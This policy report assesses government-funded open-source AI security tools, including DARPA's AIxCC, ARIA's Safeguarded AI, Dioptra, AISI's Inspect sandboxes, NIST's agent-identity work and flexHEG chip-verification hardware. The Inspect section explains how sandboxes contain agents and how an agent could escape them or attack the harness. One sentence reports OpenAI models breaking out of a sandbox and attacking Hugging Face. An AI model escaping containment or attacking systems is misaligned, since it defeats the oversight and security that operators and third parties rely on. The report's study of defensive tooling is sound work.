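**Cost.** DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and contrasted this with the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, even just a verdict on someone else's report. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successful submissions. That is far more than the number of flaws, so many submissions must have concerned the same flaws. One team's system partly crashed and submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. If DARPA counted those, they made up about half the successes, and the average cost without them was about $300.

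The cost per distinct flaw repaired is a more useful measure for a software project. DARPA counted 43 planted flaws and 11 others as patched, so the $359,000 works out to about $6,600 per flaw. That includes the computing seven teams used on the same problems, but excludes salaries and prizes. At IFP's rate, the $29.5 million in prizes would have paid for 84 years of work by government engineers.

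Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the final was. They ran fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program automatically varied inputs until something breaks, for up to six hours on each target and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Given proof of each flaw, two simple AI patching tools correctly repaired 31 and 33. The researchers concluded that a system that applied these techniques reliably for the whole contest would have finished in the top three. Three finalists' systems had severe stability problems, and one project alone needed about a terabyte of disk space. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, but they checked their account with the organisers and other finalists.

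The contest rightly rewarded reliability in security software, but it measured reliability only on DARPA's own cloud set-up and gave no points for code that outsiders could install.

Patches also need human review. Zhang and colleagues judged 16% to 21% of the patches from the two leading teams wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a later manual review of 630 AI-written patches, 20% to 40% of which passed every automatic test but were still incorrect. A typical error is to stop the crash without fixing its cause.

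Four of the seven AIxCC finalists published their code on the day of the results, and the other three followed. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) supplied the text of the MIT licence and set terms for any AI models the teams had customised. The teams therefore met the licensing condition, but seven months later *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were still largely unusable by anyone except their makers.

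A review of all seven code repositories found the same obstacles in most of them. DARPA had provided the teams with machines in Microsoft's cloud and shut that environment down after the competition's final, but the published code still depended on it. Team Atlanta's system needs more than 20 virtual machines. The teams had also separately built the same supporting software, such as tools to cap spending on AI models. None had made its parts easy to use separately, so a user can't combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patcher without rewriting one of them. Four teams later added a version or a guide for running their system locally.

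In *OSS-CRS*, a talk about the same work, Chin (2026) classed two of the seven systems as active, three as showing no activity and two as archived, meaning their owners have closed them to changes. Users of any of the seven must also supply their own AI model. In the final, about 94% of spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The prize rules explain much of this. DARPA scored results and left the design to the entrants, and rivals had no reason to share components. DARPA did require one common format, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. Chin and colleagues used that format to build OSS-CRS, a framework that runs the finalists' tools on an ordinary computer and limits what each may spend. They reported ten new flaws in eight projects using Team Atlanta's system. OpenSSF adopted the framework in April 2026. By August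 2026, the count was down to seven flaws in six projects in the version of the paper listed by USENIX (2026), which runs security conferences, but the framework now included parts from every finalist. Much of this later work would have been unnecessary if DARPA had required a shared interface from the start.

DARPA and its partner in the contest, the US health research agency ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who applied their tools to important software, with up to $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and had earned $830,000. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, a system from one of the smallest teams, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers have patched 36 of them.

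Critical infrastructure companies, the intended beneficiaries, have been slower to adopt these systems. Theori now sells its system and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five such companies. Some believed their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get internal approval. Trail of Bits had more success finding flaws in medical devices for the US health department, but it had to build an entirely new system because device software seldom comes with readable source code.

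Nobody has estimated what would exist without the prize. Stronger commercial models began finding large numbers of real flaws in the spring of 2026, less than a year after the final, so the prize may have improved flaw-finding only briefly beyond what would have happened anyway. Its open code may keep an advantage on price for longer. A Trail of Bits director says companies can spend $50,000 or more on tokens, the units AI firms bill by, when they search their code with Claude. He is comparing a rival product with his own firm's free tool, but a small project could not afford that bill anyway.

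### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's counterpart to DARPA, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI. The programme depends on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification. Tests can show that the permission check in the earlier example refuses ten particular tokens that lack an actor, but a proof would show that it refuses every such token, if the specification and its assumptions are right.

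The original plan had three parts. Some teams would develop the mathematics and an open-source toolkit for writing specifications and proofs. A single non-profit, closely resembling a focused research organisation, would then receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the toolkit. Others would apply the result to problems such as balancing energy grids. According to ARIA's *Funding* page for the programme, ARIA wanted the non-profit to have strong governance and security, and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

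ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025, after that first phase. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA decided that extending the toolkit would achieve more than paying for a specialised AI to use it. The applications part was based on the assumption that developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market, leaving room for a verified alternative, and ARIA concluded that this had proved wrong. It also dropped the planned second round of applications and turned towards cybersecurity.

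The decision looks financially defensible. ARIA lost what it had spent on the proposals but kept almost a third of its budget out of a plan it no longer believed in. Changing direction would have cost more under a signed procurement contract. The finalists lost more than ARIA did, since each had spent months designing an organisation that will not receive the grant. Founders may ask for firmer commitments the next time a government invites them to set up a non-profit around one award.

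The change benefited open code. ARIA kept the toolkit teams' contracts in place and widened their task. In May 2026 it published a revised plan with two parts, tooling and applications. It has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Other teams can apply at any time. Successful teams will build production-ready components in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks what they build. Nora Ammann has succeeded David Dalrymple, who designed the programme and remains an adviser.

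When choosing the cybersecurity teams, ARIA asked how they would bring their work into large-scale use, for example by getting an existing open-source project to accept it. DARPA mostly left that question until after its final. ARIA is still building and testing the toolkit, so it is too early to judge whether outsiders will adopt it.

### NIST's Dioptra

Dioptra is a test platform for AI models that NIST's employees and contractors wrote together. It grew out of a laboratory testbed for measuring attacks on machine learning. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap one dataset, model, attack or defence for another. A researcher could, for example, run the same attack against a model with and without a defence and compare the error rates.

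The attacks include evasion, which alters an input so that the model misreads it, and poisoning, which corrupts the training data. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* entry in the federal data catalogue links the software to the "Measure" part of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Dioptra gives organisations a way to do some of the risk analysis and tracking recommended in the framework. It is closer to a reference implementation than DARPA's contest systems are, although the framework is too general for anyone to test conformance with it.

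NIST opened Dioptra's development to the public in 2022 and issued the first full release on 26 July 2024, SC Media reported. That release added a web interface, user accounts and a record of every element of an experiment so that others can repeat it. It also met a requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that NIST help with model testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Dioptra remains available, and NIST has since issued version 1.1.0 through PyPI, Python's package index. According to Dioptra's licence notice, the contractors licensed or assigned their copyright to NIST. The catalogue entry refers users to NIST's standard terms.

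This mixed team took about three years to go from published documentation to a full release. It then survived a change of president and the end of the order that had set its deadline. None of the other instruments in the table offers that continuity as easily.

There is much less evidence that people use Dioptra. It began as a tool for researchers studying attacks on models, whereas companies that deploy agents also need to test the permissions and sandboxes around the model. A team with a standing budget can keep releasing software that few people need, so a new version is weak evidence of demand. Published test results from companies or auditors who had chosen Dioptra over a commercial tool would be much stronger evidence.

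## Whether open code is ready sooner than private code

Dioptra took about three years to reach a full release, and companies that wanted to test their models in the meantime had to use something else. This weakens the argument that governments should fund shared code because it will put working controls into use sooner.

The argument combines openness, which mostly saves time, with government involvement, which mostly causes delay. The two don't always go together. Companies such as NVIDIA release open code on their own schedule, and a ministry that orders closed software has to run the same kind of tender as one that orders open software.

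Openness saves time because a team can download a sandbox instead of writing one or going through a budget request and contract negotiation to buy one. Its security staff will still want to review the code. Once the code is public, outsiders can also fix faults and add features. Teams that agree early on how their parts will connect can use each other's work, which the finalists in DARPA's contest could not do.

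Government involvement delays a project mainly before anyone writes code. An agency has to get funding through a budget, which is usually set once a year, and then hire engineers or run a tender. Public bodies also consult, because many organisations will feel pressure to follow an official design. Consultation takes time but, unlike the other delays, can improve the code.

### Who gains from waiting

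Suppose a government announces a shared sandbox that will appear S months later. A company would need d months to build a private one, or a months to adapt the shared one once it exists. If the company starts in month t and builds its own, it finishes in month t + d. If it waits for the shared one, it finishes in month S + a. Waiting is quicker only if

S < t + d − a

A company that starts after the release doesn't have to wait for the code, so it saves d − a months if adapting the code takes less time than writing it.

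If S = 11, d = 4 and a = 1 (invented numbers), the right-hand side is t + 3, so only companies that start after month 8 gain.

| Company starts in month | Private sandbox ready in month | Shared sandbox ready in month | Time saved by using the shared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | None (six months slower) |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | None |
| 9 | 13 | 12 | 1 month |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | 2 months |
| 11 | 15 | 12 | 3 months |
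| 16 | 20 | 17 | 3 months |

If a new company starts each month for 20 months, the shared sandbox saves them a combined 33 months, all for the last twelve companies to start. If the sandbox were released six months late, the total would fall to 15 months.

Open code therefore helps latecomers more than leaders. That suits a government that aims to help hospitals, charities and small firms, which are likely to adopt agents later. Open code does less to reduce the dangers of the most capable agents, because the companies that build them need controls before others do. OpenAI already had its own sandbox when its models broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

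Companies that start shortly before the release also have to trust the announced date. A company that starts in month 9 saves one month by waiting if the sandbox arrives on time, but loses five if the release slips to month 17 and it keeps waiting. If those are the only two possibilities, it should wait only if it thinks the chance of an on-time release is better than five in six. Few government software projects deserve that much confidence, so most of the gain goes to companies that start after the code is out.

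AI coding tools shorten private projects more than public ones. Suppose that eight of the shared sandbox's eleven months go on budgets, hiring and consultation and three on writing code, and that AI halves the time for all coding and adaptation. The shared sandbox is then ready in month 9.5, a private one takes two months, and adapting the shared one takes half a month. Companies still gain only if they start after month 8, but each now saves at most 1.5 months instead of three. Only a shorter preparation stage would let companies that start earlier benefit.

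The model also assumes that a company waits for a sandbox before deploying its agent, but many don't. In their August post on agent identity, NIST's engineers write that early deployments put new features and immediate value ahead of security, under pressure to show a return on AI spending. A company like that may never build a sandbox itself. Even if it deployed its agent in month 1, shared code helps whenever the code arrives, because the agent spends fewer months running without protection.

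Guidance alone may do little for such companies. In a comment under the NIST post, a developer from the open-source project Atsign wrote that people choose the insecure patterns because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. The developer proposed making the safe way the easiest one. Atsign offers software for that purpose, but the reasoning is sound and supports providing working code rather than another document.

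### How Inspect works

Inspect is a good case for testing the model because a government wrote it, released it early and has reported who uses it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, says it opened the code in May 2024, although its list of posts dates the announcement to 21 April. J.J. Allaire, who had earlier worked on the popular open-source tools RStudio and Quarto, led the development. Allaire explains in *Case Study* (2024) that the institute chose open source to build trust and encourage others to take part, and gave Inspect the permissive MIT licence.

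An evaluation in Inspect is called a task. It consists of a dataset of questions or problems, usually with the expected answers, a solver that gets the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. One example in AISI's guide is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The simplest solver passes each question to the model and returns the answer. Other solvers add instructions, ask the model to criticise its own draft, or let it work through many steps with tools. The scorer can look for an exact match or ask another model to grade the answer. Inspect logs the whole run, so a second researcher can see why an answer failed.

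Because Inspect's parts are separate, a researcher can change one and keep the rest. To test a different model, the researcher changes one name in the command that starts the test. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, as well as models on the researcher's own machines. Changing the solver can show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the work or because it had poor tools.

Solvers that let a model run code need a safe place to run it. AISI reviewed existing sandboxes and found them too limited, according to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Some ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files, so they were unsuitable for testing whether an agent can carry out a long task on a realistic computer system.

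Inspect and the model stay outside the sandbox. When the model requests a list of the files in a folder, the exchange goes like this.

1. Inspect receives the model's request.
2. If the test allows that tool, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox.
3. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output to Inspect.
4. Inspect records the output and passes it back to the model.

The alternative is to put the whole agent program inside the sandbox. The program would then need a network connection to the model and a key to use it, and a misbehaving agent could abuse both. Keeping Inspect outside avoids this risk and also keeps the log out of the agent's reach. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox and is considering how to prevent this.

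AISI released a toolkit, which it dates to August 2025, that connects Inspect to three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with. It runs a group of containers, which are isolated programs that share one operating system, so a test can include both an attacker's computer and the server under attack. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand for computing changes. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, for high-risk tests. An agent needs a flaw in the shared operating system to escape from a container, and in a virtual machine it would also have to defeat the software that keeps the machines apart.

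The toolkit comes with a protocol for choosing how much isolation a test needs. It grades isolation on three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox stops the model from breaking out and taking over the computer underneath.
- **Network:** which other systems, including the internet, the model can reach.

Different tests need different combinations of restrictions. A test of web research might allow the internet and forbid code, while a test of hacking skill might allow any code, block the internet and run on a virtual machine, so a single scale from loose to strict could not describe both. The restrictions also depend on each other, since an agent that takes over the host may be able to switch off a network block that the host enforces. AISI wants senior officials and technical leads to use the protocol to decide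 what protection each test needs.

### Who adopted Inspect, and how quickly

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own software for Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, dated 13 November 2024, explains that the organisation had spent the previous year developing a lightweight framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After trying Inspect for three months, it announced that it would retire its framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect. The trial must have begun by about August, no more than four months after Inspect's release.

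According to AISI, Apollo switched because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". These were secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Apollo also wanted to avoid duplicating other teams' work.

Apollo was a leader in the timing model's sense. It needed a framework before Inspect existed, so it built its own, and Inspect saved it no time on that first build. Inspect saved it time later, when Apollo wanted new features and the shared code was already out. Leaders can therefore also gain from shared code if they are willing to replace something that works. Apollo wrote that the decision to switch was not straightforward, and the trial alone took three months. If building the missing sandboxes and tools would also have taken three months, Apollo has saved time only on the features it has needed since.

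METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, also uses Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR still had to do a good deal of engineering to run larger tests in the cloud, building its own open-source platform on top of Inspect. AISI helped METR, Apollo and CAISI adopt its sandboxes. An organisation without that help would probably need longer, which means a larger value of *a* in the model.

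Commercial use is harder to judge. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, hamel.dev's notes on a talk by Allaire, reports that AISI used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations and that major laboratories, including Anthropic and DeepMind, had adopted it. The claim comes from Inspect's creator, and it doesn't show whether a laboratory used Inspect for its main safety tests or just had a few researchers try it.

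Allaire wrote in 2024 that outside contributors had let Inspect evolve rapidly. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to its main code, but that total doesn't prove the claim, because it counts a person who corrected a spelling mistake the same as a person who wrote a sandbox. Better evidence would be the share of changes that came from outside AISI and the time its engineers spent reviewing them.

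There is better evidence that a shared interface saves work. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists twelve packages that connect to Inspect. One is Anthropic's Petri. Another, Control Arena, runs experiments on monitoring AI systems, and a third provides sandboxes on Amazon's cloud service. The packages' developers did not each have to write their own code for calling models and storing results.

The companion project, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes it as a place where people from different organisations can pool standardised evaluations. These still need adapting. A team working on evaluation software explains in a proposal on the fundraising site Manifund that the people who wrote the evaluations rarely designed them for this kind of reuse and have little incentive to check quality or add automated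 tests. Six people at AISI and two at CAISI gave the team detailed feedback, which at least confirms that staff at both institutes use the collection.

This evidence does not show that Inspect made anyone faster, because it has no comparison group. AISI names organisations that adopted Inspect, but not teams that tried it and chose something else, and it does not say how quickly similar teams built their own tools. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough either, since teams with strong engineers might be more likely to build their own software and would be quick with either method.

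A small experiment could settle part of the question. A funder could recruit twenty teams to build the same agent test, and randomly assign ten to use Inspect and ten to start from scratch. It would record how long each team took to get a correct result and how many hours its engineers worked. This would measure d and a directly, but not S, which depends on the government.

S was probably short for Inspect because AISI's engineers were writing a tool for their own use. AISI would have needed an evaluation framework even if nobody else had wanted one, so the extra work of helping others was mostly documentation and support. That is a strong argument for releasing code that a government already needs, but it applies less to a sandbox or permission system that a government would pay for and never run itself.

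Latecomers have also received much more from AISI than early users did. On 18 June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which divides the work into five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, for building and scoring tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes to match the risk of the work |
| Connect | A controlled route to outside models, with audit records and limits on cost |
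| Run | The machines, data and computing that a researcher works with |
| Scale | Supercomputers for running the largest open models |

AISI spent two years building this infrastructure, and it believes most teams build the same infrastructure from scratch. A team that started in mid-2024 could download little more than the first layer, while a team starting now can consult all five. However, AISI links to open code only where it exists, so teams have to write some of the software themselves from the playbook's descriptions.

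### NIST's agent-identity project

NIST began with a consultation. MeriTalk reported that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the NIST centre that produces reference designs, named its project among its priorities for 2026. The centre published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026. In *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026), NIST said it was interested in launching a demonstration and asked for comments by 2 April, eight weeks later.

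NIST's questions in the paper were basic. It asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should outlast the task or expire with it, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict what it will do. It also asked whether a demonstration was the right response.

NIST received more than 600 responses, which its engineers used for the blog post of 27 August, almost five months after the deadline. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed two months later and sets out ten principles. On 10 November Ryan Galluzzo, one of the engineers, spoke at a conference near Washington about what NIST had learned. The summary of his talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still calls the project "planned".

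In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed the project's status as "soliciting comments". (An executive order in September required federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) More than nine months after the concept paper, the centre had published a summary of the comments but no draft project description. It still has to write that description, find companies to work with, build the system in its laboratories and then write the guide. Each company must sign a research agreement before it can contribute products or expertise (NCCoE, 2026).

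The centre plans a guide to commercial products rather than open code, so the project shows how long consultation can take before building begins, but not how long a government takes to write reference code. The centre now releases material and reviews feedback continuously instead of holding fixed comment periods, which should shorten the later steps.

The nine months produced a set of principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. Together the principles address what security engineers call a "confused deputy" attack, as in the earlier permission example, where an agent with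 few rights asks a more powerful agent to fetch a record. A rule outside the model has to determine whether the request is allowed, and the powerful agent should hold only the rights that the task needs.

Consultation also widened the project. The concept paper limited the first stage to agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The October principles cover consumers as well, and NIST now plans demonstrations in both settings. The wider scope makes the result more useful but will probably delay it.

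Some of the comments revealed a disagreement about the design. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues against relying on OAuth alone, the standard behind the two-name tokens in the earlier example. SpruceID objects that a new OAuth connection with a human approval for every interaction is too slow for agents. It would give each agent a lasting identity and let it carry signed, short-lived permissions for particular tasks, which other organisations could check themselves. SpruceID builds open-source identity software of this kind, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, if NIST had published OAuth reference code in February, many companies might have copied a design when debate about it had only just begun.

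But NIST could have consulted by publishing code. SpruceID itself proposes that the centre build both versions and compare their security, overhead and ability to scale. Two rough implementations, marked as drafts, would have given the 600 respondents something to run and criticise. Industry comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also support releasing standards for agents early and changing them often, on the grounds that governance will struggle to keep pace with the technology.

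NIST can move faster on other subjects. It held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and about five months later, in October, it joined the National Security Agency and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents escape their controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI, now called CAISSI, helped write them and that an existing task group of NIST's AI consortium gave feedback. The subject was narrower than agent identity, which may explain some of the speed, but a standing group of experts may also be quicker to consult than the whole public.

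### The pace of industry

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), version 1.0 of a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is dated 20 March, 13 days before NIST's deadline for comments. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is working code, followed in April. These dates don't show how long the work took, because neither group had to consult the public and both could start before NIST announced anything.

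The result is different for sandboxes. In December 2025, InfoQ's *Open-Source Agent Sandbox Enables Secure Deployment of AI Agents on Kubernetes* described Agent Sandbox, an open-source addition to Kubernetes that runs code written by AI models. AISI had released its toolkit four months earlier, so the British government was at least keeping up with industry. Inspect's framework had by then been public for more than a year.

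Inspect's sandboxes are for tests that end, while Agent Sandbox can also keep an agent's working environment alive for long periods, with a stable identity and storage that survives a restart. A company can pause a sandbox and resume it later, and it can keep a pool of sandboxes running so that a new agent doesn't have to wait for one to start. For isolation, Agent Sandbox uses gVisor, which puts a barrier between the program and the machine's operating system. It can also use Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine. A company that wanted to deploy agents would have had to adapt AISI's toolkit heavily to get these features, however early the toolkit came out.

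The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the clearest case of early agreement on an interface. Anthropic published it in late 2024 as a common way for AI models to find and use outside tools and data. Connecting five kinds of agent to 20 tools could require 100 connectors without a shared protocol, one for each pairing, but only 25 with it, one for each agent and each tool. By February 2026 MCP was established enough for Booth and colleagues to list it first among the standards that NIST's project might use.

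MCP spread before its users had settled how to control access. SpruceID finds that MCP permissions are frequently under-specified. NIST's engineers point to a feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information mid-task. This can keep the agent on course, but someone could also use it to collect passwords. MCP's documentation warns against that use, although a warning is much weaker than a check in code. Companies that adopted MCP early got their connections sooner but will have to add some controls later.

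That suggests governments could avoid most of the delay in the timing model by paying to add missing controls to open code that people already use. S would then be the time needed to write one component. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026, partly works this way. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST, the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of agent protocols through its Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems programme.

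The initiative also began with a CAISI request for information on agent security, due by 9 March, and listening sessions planned from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. MCP's developers and the companies using it didn't have to wait for the answers. If a public grant for better permission checks arrives late, they still have a working protocol, whereas companies waiting for a new government sandbox would have nothing to use. It is harder to tell whether the grant would add anything, because large AI companies depend on MCP and might pay for the same checks themselves.

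## Open verification hardware for AI chips

Verification hardware for AI chips would let a developer prove one narrow fact about a computation, such as its size, and keep the rest secret. If two rival states agreed not to train AI models beyond a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its models. Governments can improve agent protocols by adding to code that people already run, but nobody sells a finished verification device for them to build on. This is why advocates press so hard for public money for this hardware.

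### What attestation can already prove

Some AI chips on sale today can produce signed evidence of what they run, which is called attestation. NVIDIA's confidential computing features, for example, do this for workloads that run in a protected, encrypted environment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using this kind of technology to record how a model was trained.

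1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip's protected memory and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with the secret key.
3. The hardware also signs a temporary key, which then signs the code and data that the developer loads for training.
4. The developer gives an auditor a full log of the software and data.
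5. The auditor recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures against the public key.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine chip ran that code on that data, but the auditor has also seen the code and the data. An automatic check inside the protected environment could avoid this disclosure by examining the log and signing a certificate showing only that the run passed.

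Attestation depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, and current versions offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that these versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or running the largest models. A developer can also switch attestation off and run a forbidden workload on the same machines.

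### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would close these gaps, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The original idea came from David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and ARIA commissioned the report. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much smaller processor.

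A guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules and signs certificates. It can be far slower than the AI chip because it only needs to recompute a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip.

The guarantee processor needs access to the data going in and out of the AI chip, through a component that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. One chip's work looks much the same whatever the job, but the traffic between chips shows when thousands of them are training a single model. An interlock between the chip and its memory would have to handle about three terabytes a second on NVIDIA's H100. The connection to the wider network carries only about 128 gigabytes a second, so Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card, which data centres can replace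 without redesigning the chip. Data that chips in the same server exchange directly doesn't pass through the network card, although the card may be able to read the chips' memory.

The enclosure protects both processors from physical attack. In one version, sensors measure the electrical resistance of a conductive mesh around the chips. If someone cuts the mesh, the resistance changes and the system erases its keys, so it can no longer sign certificates. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Seals and cameras would be simpler, but they only reveal a break-in afterwards. That may be enough to deter secret cheating, but it would not stop a state that had decided to abandon the agreement openly.

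The rules will change, so the guarantee processor has to accept new firmware, the low-level software it runs. Suppose five states control the rules and a change needs approval from at least three of them. The processor hashes the update, checks each signature against its list of the states' five public keys, and installs the update once it has valid signatures from three different states. A chip's owner might refuse to install a stricter rule, so the states could also make the chip stop working unless it receives a new licence every few months.

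### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Suppose the states agree to cap each training run at 10^26 floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and regulators use the number of FLOPs used in training as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Developers could declare their own totals, but a dishonest developer could describe one large run as several unrelated small ones.

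In Petrie and Aarne's method, every message between chips carries a log of all the computing that could have influenced it. The table follows two chips, A and B, through a small example.

| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips restart with empty memory | A: 0 | B: 0 |
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result and log to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
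| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result and log back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The log at chip A now correctly adds up to 3,000. If the chips had passed on a single running total, B would have reported 3,000, A would have added its own 2,000 again, and the count would have reached 5,000. Under a limit of 4,000, that error would have made a compliant developer appear to have broken the limit.

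At the end of the run, the guarantee processor compares the total with the limit and signs a certificate showing only whether the run stayed below the limit. The other state checks the signature without learning the exact total or anything else about the model. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

A developer could still stop just under the limit, save the model and feed it, disguised as training data, into a new run. The interlock therefore records a hash of all data that comes in from outside. An auditor can later confirm that a hash belongs to ordinary human-written data, or the rules can require a waiting period before outside data is used. A developer limited to 10^26 FLOPs per run would need ten runs to reach 10^27, and nine three-month waits between them would take at least 27 months (Petrie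 and Aarne say 30).

The method misses some work, such as failed attempts at generating training data, because a chip that discards a result never passes on its log. It also needs a reliable count of what each chip did, which could come from the chip's own counters, the code it ran or its power use.

### Why rivals need an open design

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design of the guarantee processor to be open source, so that the United States and China can each check it for hidden surveillance and deliberate weaknesses. A company can buy a closed sandbox from a vendor it trusts, but the two countries have no such vendor in common. If either designed the processor in secret, the other would have to assume that it contained a backdoor.

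To confirm that a factory followed the published design, each side would also need to pick finished chips at random, scan or dismantle them, and compare them with the published files. As a further safeguard, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result if they disagree.

The enclosure's design is harder to make public, because makers of tamper-proof hardware commonly rely on secrecy. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security hardware, and their makers had published little about how they resist tampering. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs flexHEG research, normally requires open licences but allows an exception for tamper-evidence designs that publication might weaken. Rival states may therefore have to test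 the enclosure by attacking it, without being able to publish everything they learn.

### What exists, and who paid for it

SFF announced in 2024 that it expected to give $1–4 million for flexHEG research, and asked for convincing prototypes within 12 months. Petrie and Aarne mention one early prototype, which measures a chip's power use. ARIA's contribution to flexHEG was the design study.

Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is testing recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). Recomputation means copying a model's inputs and outputs from the network, running some of the inputs again and checking whether the outputs match. This is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

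The startup Lucid Computing has set up H100 servers as a testbed for verification equipment. According to its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a government-funded research institute hosts the testbed, and the institute's specialists try to defeat the equipment. They write the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the two sides agreed before testing began on how to publish the results. Lucid also runs a smaller site in Sunnyvale, California. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, researchers get free access if they publish their results, but they aren't guaranteed any AI chips.

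These projects test parts of a verification system, and neither is a complete flexHEG. In August 2026, IFP wrote that most of the promising verification technologies did not yet have working prototypes.

### IFP's proposals

An essay in IFP's Launch Sequence, a collection of project ideas, calls for a three-year, publicly backed open programme costing about $30 million. The essay's author also co-wrote the flexHEG reports. The programme would build the guarantee processor, interlock, enclosure and update system, and show that a prototype works in realistic conditions. Industry would handle production, building to the open specifications. The essay suggests either a DARPA-style programme or a focused research organisation, and warns that scattered academic grants would be slow and disconnected from the newest chips.

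Petrie and Aarne estimate that a similar effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their labour estimates allow a rough check on IFP's figure.

| Part of the work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| A tamper-evident enclosure that existing data centres could add | 2 to 10 |
| The guarantee processor, starting with a study of existing network cards | 12 to 44 |
| A way to record what the chips computed and confirm that the record is true | About 24 |
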